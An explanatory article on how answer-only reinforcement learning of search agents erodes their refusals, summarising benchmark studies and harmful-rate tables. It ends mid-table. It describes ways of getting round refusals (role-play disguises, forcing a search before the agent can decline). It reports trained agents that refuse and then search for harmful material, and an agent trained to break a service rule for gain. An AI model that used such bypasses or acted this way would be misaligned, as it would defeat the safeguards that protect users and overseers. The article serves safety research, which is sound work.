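# Safety rewards in reinforcement learning of search and deep-research agents

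## How search agents are trained by rewarding correct answers

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results, and repeats until it can answer. A deep-research agent runs many more searches and writes a long report with sources. Developers commonly train both with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For search agents, the score has usually depended on whether the final answer is correct. Several research groups have found that this training can make a model less safe than it was before. One way to address this is to add safety rewards, which are extra terms in the score for safe answers, safe queries or well-judged refusals. Their effect depends on how the ordinary score shapes the agent.

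Older systems did not use reinforcement learning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches once, often using the user's question as the query, and the model answers from the results. Other systems let the model search repeatedly, but guided it with hand-written prompts or trained it to imitate recorded examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says the field moved to reinforcement learning because prompted behaviour adapts poorly to unfamiliar tasks and good recorded examples are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning can train a model using only questions with known answers.

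### One rollout

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that much later work copies. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer in separate pairs of tags. When the model writes the closing tag of a query, the software pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. The prompt allows unlimited searching, but the software stops the model after four actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence asking it to rethink.

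A rollout is one complete attempt, from the request through the reasoning and searches to the final answer. Jin and colleagues give an example from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model is asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. It reasons that it must look this up, searches for "Curious fragrance information", and retrieves a passage that names Britney Spears. After more reasoning, it searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and reads that Spears comes from McComb, Mississippi. That is enough to answer the question, but the model searches a third time, for the location of McComb, and reads an encyclopedia entry about the town. It then answers "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but it may equally have been unnecessary, and the reward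 is the same either way. The same model, when trained to reason without a search engine, named Beyoncé as the singer and answered Houston.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) still uses this format, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the prompt, the same limit of four turns, and newer Qwen3 models.

### The objective

Training searches for model weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;R)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x;R)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x;R)\big].$$

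Here $x$ is a question from the training set $D$, $R$ is the search engine, $y$ is a rollout, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over rollouts. The first term is the average reward. The second term subtracts a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

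In practice, this second term only weakly preserves the original model's good habits, including refusals. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set it to zero for one of their two models in *R1-Searcher*, a closely related method. The penalty also applies only to rollouts for the training questions, so it discourages drift in how the model handles trivia but limits changes in its response to a request for bomb-making instructions only indirectly, through whatever processing the two kinds of request share inside the network.

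The reward in Search-R1 is exact match:

$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{EM}(a_{\mathrm{pred}},a_{\mathrm{gold}}),$$

which equals 1 if the agent's answer is identical to the reference answer after normalisation (a clean-up that typically ignores capital letters and punctuation) and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends on the final answer alone. Queries, passages and reasoning earn nothing in themselves. A refusal scores 0, and so does an honest "I don't know", which puts both level with a wrong guess. Jin and colleagues considered a separate reward for correct formatting unnecessary, because their model already kept to the format. They also decided against training a neural network to do the scoring, citing its cost and the sensitivity of language models to the particular form of reward.

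A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that the search engine supplied. The update normally adjusts the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, but applying it to retrieved passages would train the model to produce Wikipedia articles. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, which excludes them from the update. In their comparison across seven question sets, masking raised the average exact match of a 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3% to 43.1%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 30.3%. The masked passages stay in the model's context, so they still influence everything it writes afterwards, even when their content is dangerous.

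### PPO and GRPO

The reward is given once, at the end of a rollout, but the update has to adjust the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. The two usual algorithms compute an advantage for each token, a number that is positive if the outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Both algorithms also clip the update. In Jin and colleagues' settings, once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further in that direction during the same update does not improve the training objective.

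The algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the rollout. With Jin and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose an accurate critic predicts 0.3 just before the search for Spears's birthplace and 0.9 once the passage naming McComb has arrived. If the answer is right, the birthplace query gets most of the credit, with an advantage of about +0.7 for each of its tokens, compared with about +0.1 for those of the unnecessary third query.

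GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without a critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Jin and colleagues sample five rollouts. If these score 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation; the sample version gives +1.10 and −0.73.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a correct rollout, the decisive query and the superfluous one therefore both receive +1.22, as would a reckless query.

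Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large effect on the model's update. If one rollout in five succeeds, its advantage is +2.0 and each failure's is −0.5. If all five score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

The choice between PPO and GRPO made little difference to accuracy in three of the four comparisons by Jin and colleagues, with GRPO finishing about one point ahead. In the fourth, which used a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, PPO was clearly better (43.1% against 35.0%). GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Both algorithms improved accuracy, which is what the reward measures. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, averaged 38.5% exact match, against 30.4% for RAG and 18.1% for answering from memory. In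 one run that the team tracked in detail, the model also searched more often as training went on.

### What different teams reward

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, surveys 13 frameworks for training models to use tools. Ten include search, eight include running code, and most of the 13 base rewards on outcomes. According to the study's comparison of three reward designs, Search-R1 rewards only the answer, R1-Searcher adds a bonus for searching, and ARPO adds partial credit for individual steps.

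Song and colleagues train their model in two stages. The first uses 350 questions to teach the model to call the search engine. It rewards the model with 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, but gives no reward for the answer. The second stage drops the search reward, deducts 2 points for bad format, and rewards word overlap with the reference answer. Overlap is measured by the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. For example, if the reference answer has two words and the model gives only one of them, "McComb", it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, whereas exact match would give 0.

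*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARPO, which also rewards the final answer. It adds 0.1 when a correct, well-formed rollout has used both search and Python code, and gives −1 for broken format. ARPO doesn't grade individual steps, but assigns them credit through the way it samples rollouts. Dong and colleagues noticed that a model's uncertainty about its next words jumps just after a tool returns a result. Where the jump is large enough, ARPO splits the rollout into several continuations. Tokens before the split in effect share the average advantage of the branches, and tokens after it carry the advantage of their own branch, so a step's credit depends on the outcomes it leads to.

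*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the F1 score as its reward and gives 0.1 to a well-formed rollout whose answer shares no words with the reference. Yang and colleagues describe their reward as the simplest common denominator of earlier work, but the schedule in their appendix has six levels, from 1.0 for a correct and well-formed answer down to 0. The table shows how much the designs differ by applying each published formula to three possible endings for the perfume question.

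| Reward | "McComb, Mississippi" after searching | "McComb" after searching | Refusal in the answer tags, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Song and colleagues, first stage | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Song and colleagues, second stage | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues based their safety findings on agents trained with the reward schedule in the last row. Their definition of a well-formed rollout requires a search, so a correct answer earns 1.0 after a search but only 0.8 from memory. A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the agent searched in the proper format, and 0.3 if the passages it retrieved also contained the right answer. An agent that fails to answer correctly therefore earns more if it searched. This mildly encourages searching, and plain Search-R1 has no equivalent incentive.

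*SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward if the agent searches and its answer earns some credit, and 0.2 if the evidence it noted down contains the reference answer. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent draft an answer after each step and rewards any improvement over its best earlier draft. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes it as common practice to count the F1 score only if the format is correct.

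A team that cares only about accuracy has little reason to replace the simple answer-only reward with a finer one. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that training on F1 was less stable than training on exact match, produced longer answers, and led to lower scores on both measures. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the Search-R1 method averaged 49.5% exact match with the Qwen3-8B model, while three methods with finer credit assignment scored 49.1%, 47.2% and 44.6%.

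None of these designs scores harm. Lin and colleagues' table of representative reward functions covers correctness, retries, search cost, evidence quality and the length of the path to an answer, but not safety.

### The starting model and its training questions

A search agent inherits whatever safety it has from the model it is built on. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on examples and human preferences, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. The instruction-tuned model usually does more than refuse. Yang and colleagues observed that Qwen, when asked how to launder money, often declines and then continues with "Instead", offering to explain the legal consequences. Jin and colleagues trained both base and instruction-tuned models and found that both ended with similar training rewards. The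 safety studies concentrate on instruction-tuned models because a base model has few refusals for training to weaken.

The training questions rarely call for those refusals. Jin and colleagues used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two large collections of factual questions with short answers. Song and colleagues took about 8,100 questions from HotpotQA and a similar collection, and Chen and colleagues took 19,938 from another such collection. These collections test factual knowledge and contain almost no harmful requests, so the agent can finish training without meeting a request it should refuse. In that case, its reward doesn't depend on whether it keeps the habit of refusing.

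### Measuring accuracy and harm

Most of the comparisons between safety rewards use measures from *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Illinois and Amazon. *SafeSearch* reports accuracy as exact match, which here means the share of test questions that the agent answers correctly. Exact match is strict, and one of Chen and colleagues' agents scored 43.5% on HotpotQA by this measure but 63.6% when a language model judged its answers.

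To measure safety, Zhan and colleagues give each harmful request and the agent's response to a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, which labels the response safe or unsafe. The harmful rate is the share of responses labeled unsafe. Each safe response also gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores low, while a response that offers, for example, legal context or a safer alternative without operational detail scores high. Helpfulness given safety is the average score of the safe responses.

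This last number excludes unsafe responses, so it is meaningful only alongside the harmful rate. For example, an agent that answers 80 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and averages 3 on the 20 it handles safely scores higher on this measure than an agent that handles all 100 safely and averages 2.

Yang and colleagues use a different scale. Their judge, Prometheus-2, rates refusal, the safety of the whole response and the safety of each search query from 1 to 5. They then rescale the ratings to 0–100, with higher numbers safer. A safety score of 70 does not correspond to a harmful rate of 30%.

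Zhan and colleagues draw harmful requests from three test sets. They use 919 requests from RRB, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, which pools requests from earlier benchmarks. StrongREJECT supplies 313 plainly worded harmful instructions. WildTeaming supplies 500 adversarial prompts, which disguise the request with role-play and other tricks to get around refusals. The disguises were effective against Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which, without a search tool, had a harmful rate of 81.7% on WildTeaming, compared with 14.3% on StrongREJECT.

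Three more sets measure accuracy. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions that a single fact can answer. HotpotQA questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, as the perfume question does. Zhan and colleagues test on 500 questions from each of these two sets. They say they trained on the same 79,168 questions as Search-R1, drawn from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Jin and colleagues, however, say the Search-R1 questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so it is unclear whether Zhan and colleagues trained on TriviaQA. The third set, Bamboogle, which neither team trained on, has 125 hand-written two-step questions that a popular search engine failed to answer directly. With so few questions, one answer moves the score by 0.8 points, and at 40% accuracy the standard error is more than four points.

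## How much harmful output rises with retrieval and with answer-only training

A search agent differs from the instruction-tuned model it started as because it has a search tool and reinforcement learning has changed its weights. Comparing the finished agent with the original model measures only the combined effect of both changes. They can be separated by also testing the untrained agent, which is the original model with a search tool and a prompt explaining how to use it. The effect of the tool is the difference in harmful output between the original model and the untrained agent, and the effect of training is the difference between the untrained agent and the agent after answer-only training.

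### Four set-ups compared

Zhan and colleagues compared four set-ups. The plain model answers from memory, and the RAG system always searches with the user's request as the query. The untrained agent writes its own queries and may search up to three times, or not at all. The answer-only agent is the same agent after 300 steps of PPO, with a reward for exact match and a small penalty for bad formatting. The three set-ups with retrieval use BM25, a keyword-matching method, to get three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. All four set-ups share a prompt instruction to support "ANY user instruction", which may discourage refusals.

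| Harmful rate (%) | Plain model | RAG | Untrained agent | Answer-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RRB | 16.2 | 44.3 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildTeaming | 81.7 | 87.3 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RRB | 29.8 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WildTeaming | 87.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.6 |

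For the 7-billion-parameter model on RRB, the tool added 12.9 points and training added 3.3, so the tool accounts for about 80% of the rise. The 3.3 points are only about twice the standard deviation between runs. Training had a larger effect on StrongREJECT, where it added 9.0 points and the tool added 13.0. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the tool added 10.0 points on RRB and training added 11.6. On StrongREJECT, the tool added 21.4 and training added 10.8. Both effects are small on WildTeaming because its disguised requests already elicit harmful output from the plain models more than 80% of the time.

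The tool raised the 7-billion-parameter model's exact match, averaged over the three question sets, by 4.2 points and its average harmful rate by 9.4 points. Training raised exact match by another 9.2 points and the harmful rate by another 5.2. Training therefore improved accuracy more and increased harmful output less than the tool did, although a developer can't do this training without the tool.

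This arithmetic measures the search tool's effect on the original weights, but the trained weights may respond to the tool differently. Testing this would require a fifth set-up, the trained model with its search tool switched off, which Zhan and colleagues did not include. If that model refused as reliably as the original, the harm attributed to training would come from the combination of training and search.

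All three Qwen models were more harmful with RAG than as untrained agents. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's freedom not to search. The gap is widest for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested. Its harmful rate on RRB was 10.5% without a tool and 11.8% as an untrained agent, and on StrongREJECT it fell slightly, from 8.8% to 7.9%. RAG roughly doubled both rates. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, by contrast, became much more harmful as an agent. Its rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.9% to 11.2%, about the same as with RAG. Zhan and colleagues lacked the resources to train either model, so they did not test whether answer-only training would harm a model that handles the tool as well as Qwen2.5-14B does.

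The estimated effect of training also depends on the judge. Zhan and colleagues labelled 192 responses for safety by hand. Their usual judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with those labels 89.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 94.3%. When they rescored the 7-billion-parameter agents with Claude, the rise in harmful output from training shrank to 2.5 points on RRB, 5.2 on StrongREJECT and 0.3 on WildTeaming. They did not rescore the plain model, so there is no Claude-based estimate of the rise from adding the search tool.

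### An answer-only agent that became safer

The increases above come from training with PPO. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, again rewarding only correct answers, the agent's harmful rate fell from 29.1% to 23.0% on RRB, from 27.3% to 20.0% on StrongREJECT and from 83.9% to 78.8% on WildTeaming. On WildTeaming, the trained agent was also slightly less harmful than the plain model.

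The GRPO agent was about as accurate as the PPO agent on TriviaQA (54.7% against 54.9%) and slightly more accurate on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. However, its safe responses were less helpful, averaging 2.29 on RRB against 2.55 for the PPO agent, so it probably gave more bare refusals.

It is too early to credit GRPO itself for this result. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO and report a KL coefficient of 0.05 for it, five times the value for PPO. They also added a term that penalises drops in the likelihood of selected tokens. If the answer-only run used the same settings, both measures would have kept the model, including its refusal behaviour, closer to its starting point. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require comparing PPO and GRPO at the same KL strength. Still, the result shows that search accuracy can rise substantially without a loss of safety, even when the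 reward has no safety term.

### A second team's runs

Shen, Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University (2026) repeated most of the comparison in *COMPASS* while testing their own safety method. They used the same three sets of harmful requests and the same copy of Wikipedia, also searched with BM25. They trained their answer-only agents by the Search-R1 method with PPO, and added Llama 3.1-8B, a model from a different family. Their main judge was GPT-4o-mini, and they rescored the Qwen systems with two stronger models.

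The table gives the average harmful rate over the three tests. The last two columns show the change from the plain model to the untrained agent, and from the untrained agent to the answer-only agent.

| Team, model and judge | Plain model | Untrained agent | Answer-only agent | Tool | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 3B, GPT-OSS-20B | 49.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 | +10.6 | +7.8 |
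| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 52.0 | +9.4 | +5.2 |
| The same, trained with GRPO | 37.4 | 46.8 | 40.6 | +9.4 | −6.2 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen 7B, GPT-4o-mini | 45.9 | 52.1 | 57.8 | +6.2 | +5.7 |
| The same, judged by Qwen3-Max | 41.5 | 59.3 | 66.7 | +17.8 | +7.4 |
| The same, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4 | 61.4 | 67.4 | +15.0 | +6.0 |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 8B, GPT-4o-mini | 19.1 | 27.3 | 43.9 | +8.2 | +16.6 |

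The two teams report fairly similar increases from PPO training on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 5 and 8 points in these rows. They agree less about the tool's effect, and Shen and colleagues' own estimate of it nearly triples when Qwen3-Max replaces GPT-4o-mini as judge of the same systems. Whether the tool accounts for half of the increase or 70% of it therefore depends heavily on the judge.

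With Llama, by contrast, training raised the harmful rate twice as much as the tool did. Most of the increase from training came from RRB, where the rate rose from 16.4% to 49.1%. Average exact match rose only from 30.1% to 31.1%, still below the 33.7% that the plain model scored from memory. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller loss of safety in their search-trained Llama. With untampered rollouts, it scored 92.5 out of 100 on refusal, against 96.2 for the instruction-tuned model. Their reward, training data and judge were all different, so search training can evidently make Llama much less safe but does not always do so.

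### Retrieval without any training

Evidence for the search tool's effect also comes from a wider range of models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave search tools to five instruction-tuned models without changing their weights. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The study compared each model without retrieval, with Wikipedia, and with the open web through DuckDuckGo. A judge model measured refusals and scored responses for safety from 1 to 5.

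On the harmful questions in the XSTest benchmark, the five models refused an average of 97% of requests without retrieval and 80% with Wikipedia. On SafeArena, a collection of harmful web tasks, the average fell from 84% to 63%. Switching from Wikipedia to the web in the same software lowered these figures by only about two points, to 78% and 61%. For harmful requests, nearly all of the decline therefore came with access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues emphasise that safety declines as access broadens. The most striking case was Mistral, which refused 86% of SafeArena requests without retrieval and 47% with one of the web agents, about the same as a version of the model whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed.

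When a model stops refusing a harmful request, its answer isn't always harmful. With Wikipedia retrieval, the average safety score on SafeArena fell noticeably, from 4.5 to 4.0, but stayed near the safe end of the scale.

Yu and colleagues then varied the amount and quality of retrieval, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One query returning one document was enough to cause most of the decline in safety. Retrieving ten documents at each of four steps reduced safety only slightly more. Better queries, which tripled the share of relevant documents found, left safety about the same or slightly improved it. On 250 harmless prompts, retrieval made no significant difference to the safety score. They also instructed the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. With Wikipedia, this raised the average refusal rate on SafeArena to 72%,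 recovering a little under half of the drop from the original 84%.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even retrieved pages that contained warnings or opposed the harmful activity raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 25% over no retrieval. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related effect for tools in general. With identical prompts and policies, models that followed the rules in a text-only setting broke them when they could act through tools.

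Harmful output can be much more common when the tool returns exactly what a harmful request needs. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a real page chosen for how much it would enable the harm. Qwen2.5-7B opened the page for 70% of the requests and answered 56% of all requests harmfully. Zhan and colleagues' untrained agent, built on the same model, had a harmful rate of 29% on RRB, where it had to find its own material in Wikipedia. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap is only suggestive. The 2026 experiment also didn't test the models without the tool, so it can't show how much retrieval added to their harmful output. Mistral-7B opened the page for just 8% of requests but answered 67% of all requests harmfully, nearly always from memory.

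### Harmless training data without a safety term

Besides reinforcement learning, developers can use supervised fine-tuning to turn a model into an agent, training it to imitate recorded examples of completed tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open models on harmless examples of web navigation and code writing, and two commercial models on only the code examples. All five became more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1-8B completed 24% of the harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 62% after. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 50% to 78% on harmful code tasks.

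Some of this increase comes from greater competence. Before fine-tuning, Llama could complete only 2% of ordinary web tasks, and a model that can't operate a website is unlikely to succeed in misusing one. Refusal rates better indicate whether a model became more willing to comply. Llama's fell from 32% to 8%, so it did become more compliant. Qwen2.5-7B's completion rate on harmful web tasks rose from 14% to 57% after fine-tuning, even though its refusal rate also rose, from 3% to 13%. It had hardly ever refused before fine-tuning, so most of its increase must come from better execution.

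The same ambiguity is smaller for question answering, since an instruction-tuned model can already write a harmful answer from memory. Some ambiguity remains because an agent that has learned to search well may produce more specific and usable information without being more willing to comply, and a judge may then label more of its responses unsafe.

### The case that verifiable rewards preserve safety

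Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not have to weaken safety. A verifiable reward is based on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The exact-match reward for search agents is verifiable, so their argument ought to apply to it.

They treat a model's response to a prompt $x$ as a choice among a finite number of token paths, which are patterns of reasoning. Their first assumption is that each path $r$ has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. If training fully optimises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the new probability of each path is

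$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

Training thus multiplies the original probability of a path by a factor that grows with its chance of success, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The change in the average probability of a safe response follows directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

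The covariance is negative if the paths that earn more reward tend to be less safe. Cho and colleagues' second assumption is that safety and success are independent, which makes the covariance zero, so safety does not change.

A small example shows how much this second assumption matters. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, earning nothing, and answers it unsafely 20% of the time, earning a reward of 1. With $\beta=1$, training raises the probability of the unsafe answer to 40%. With $\beta=0.001$, the value Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1, training raises it to practically 100%. Cho and colleagues also show that, when independence fails, safety can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the old and new path probabilities. With $\beta=0.001$, that limit is about 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more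 than 1.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent benefits from breaking a rule. In one of them, the agent can complete more work by making more calls to an outside service than its instructions allow. A quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict between the rule and the benefit of breaking it. After 128 GRPO updates, the agent broke the rule and benefited from it in 97.9% of attempts on the service task.

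Answer-only search training has no such direct conflict. On a trivia question, nearly every path is safe, so safety hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. Harmful requests are almost absent from the training questions and earn no reward. The theorem therefore implies almost no change in either case, but the PPO agents changed by 5 points or more on average under most judges. The likely explanation is that the theorem's solution sets the path probabilities for each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes the model more likely to search for a singer's birthplace can also make it more likely to search for a way to launder money.

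The first assumption is also easier to break with a search tool. The safety of a path depends on what the search engine returns, so $s(r)$ stays fixed only if the engine and its documents do. A path that is safe with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia may be unsafe on the open web. Even if both assumptions held, the theorem would not cover the rise in harmful output from adding the tool, because it compares a model before and after training in the same setting.

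Cho and colleagues support the theory with experiments on mathematics and code, without tools. They compared six models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models on 1,418 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful output fell by an average of 3.2 points. In two models fine-tuned by imitation, it rose by an average of 24.8 points.

But when the published rates are weighted by test set size, the whole average improvement of 3.2 points comes from two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model had not learned to refuse and started with harmful rates between 42% and 76%. The other four models became more harmful, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Three of those four started from instruction-tuned models, as search agents usually do. The largest increase was in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose harmful rate on the biggest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

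The training also did little to improve those instruction-tuned models. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 95.5% to 95.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 81.6% to 82.2% on harder problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics became slightly worse on both. Training that barely changes a model's ability is a weak test of whether improving that ability makes the model less safe. By comparison, answer-only training raised the HotpotQA score of Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter search agent from 28.1% to 38.3%.

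The gap between reinforcement learning and imitation still looks real, and it fits the large increases that Hahm and colleagues found after imitation training. Some evidence from agents also suggests that earlier safety training can survive. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on 144 tasks with simulated tools. The agents kept 84% of the safety gains, although the researchers had expected the second stage to erase them. For search agents, the best support for Cho and colleagues' position is the GRPO agent that gained about 10 points of accuracy while becoming less harmful, but that result comes from one training configuration on one 7-billion-parameter model.

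## Why refusals fail once the agent starts searching

A model learns to refuse from examples of written replies during instruction tuning, and it learns to search from trivia questions during search training. Neither shows it how to handle a harmful request when a search tool is available. Its response then depends largely on whether it begins by declining or by writing a query.

### What the reward teaches about queries

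A search engine looks for documents that share the query's words or meaning, so a query close to the user's question is likely to find the answer. When the answer is right, the outcome reward reinforces the whole rollout, including the query. Over thousands of trivia questions, the model learns to turn whatever the user asks into a query, and it can do the same with harmful requests.

Refusal training encourages Qwen to decline to explain money laundering and offer to describe the legal consequences instead. Its next search query is then likely to be about the consequences rather than the method.

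The reward that Yang and colleagues used also favours searching, since a valid format has to include a search.

| Outcome of the rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, reference answer in the retrieved passages | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, reference answer not retrieved | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 0.1 |
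| No answer, invalid format | 0 |

A direct refusal therefore earns 0.1 at most. A wrong answer after a search earns slightly more, but GRPO can turn that difference into a large update. Suppose the model attempts a hard question five times and fails each time. Two rollouts retrieve the reference answer and earn 0.3, two search without finding it and earn 0.2, and one answers without searching and earns 0.1. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.075, so the advantages are +1.07, −0.27 and −1.60. The rollout without a search gets the strongest negative update. Under plain exact match, all five would score 0 and this update would not occur.

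Yang and colleagues applied this reward only to ordinary questions, so any damage to refusals had to carry over from those.

### When the agent is free to refuse

The first version of the Oxford study is *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe* (2025). Yang, Padarha and colleagues tested two models trained with PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They used 299 one-sentence harmful instructions from four public benchmarks, on subjects such as financial crime, fake news and abuse. The agents searched either a copy of Wikipedia or the web through Google. The 2026 revision covers 1,170 instructions and adds GRPO and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

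To check its judge model, the team had two people independently score 100 of the Qwen agent's responses and the 176 queries in them. The judge's scores had a correlation of at least 0.82 with theirs on each of the three measures, and were within one point on the five-point scale at least 82% of the time. The human raters were stricter, giving the answers an average safety score of 70 out of 100, compared with the judge's 75. The judge sometimes missed harmful content in neutral wording, and sometimes wrongly marked a second attempt at a search as reluctance to help. The true safety scores are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

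When they responded normally, the trained agents refused about as firmly as the models they started from. With Wikipedia, PPO training raised Qwen's refusal score from 91.8 to 92.5 and Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. With web search, the scores fell slightly after training, by 4.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama.

After training, the Qwen agent also continued to redirect harmful requests to safer topics. When asked how to abuse a child, it declined and searched for ways to prevent child abuse. Even so, 18.7% of its Wikipedia queries and 23.4% of its web queries were harmful, typically because the first query repeated the request. In one case, the agent declined to help hack a bank and offered to suggest ways of testing the bank's security, but then searched for common hacking techniques.

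Llama usually refuses without offering an alternative, and the trained agent seldom searched after refusing. It wrote only 23 Wikipedia queries in response to 299 requests, and more than half of those queries, about 12, were harmful. Its average query-safety score, 41.3, is therefore a poor guide to how often it searched for something dangerous.

### When the search comes first

Yang and colleagues then made the agents search before they could decline. Some tests used instructions that a user could write, and others required control over how the model's response began. Refusal fell by up to 23.8% (Llama with Wikipedia), answer safety by up to 31.8% (Qwen with the web) and query safety by up to 69.6% (Llama with the web), each compared with the same trained agent when it was free to refuse. The first version of the paper reported larger falls for the same tests, of up to 41.2%, 66.6% and 82.4%,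 because it expressed each fall as a share of the gap between the trained agent and one built on a base model, which seldom refuses.

None of these percentages isolates the effect of search training, because an instruction-tuned model also becomes less safe when it has to search first. The table adds scores for the starting models from a separate comparison in the revised study. The ranges for the trained agents cover the two versions of the test that lowered safety the most.

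| Model and condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|
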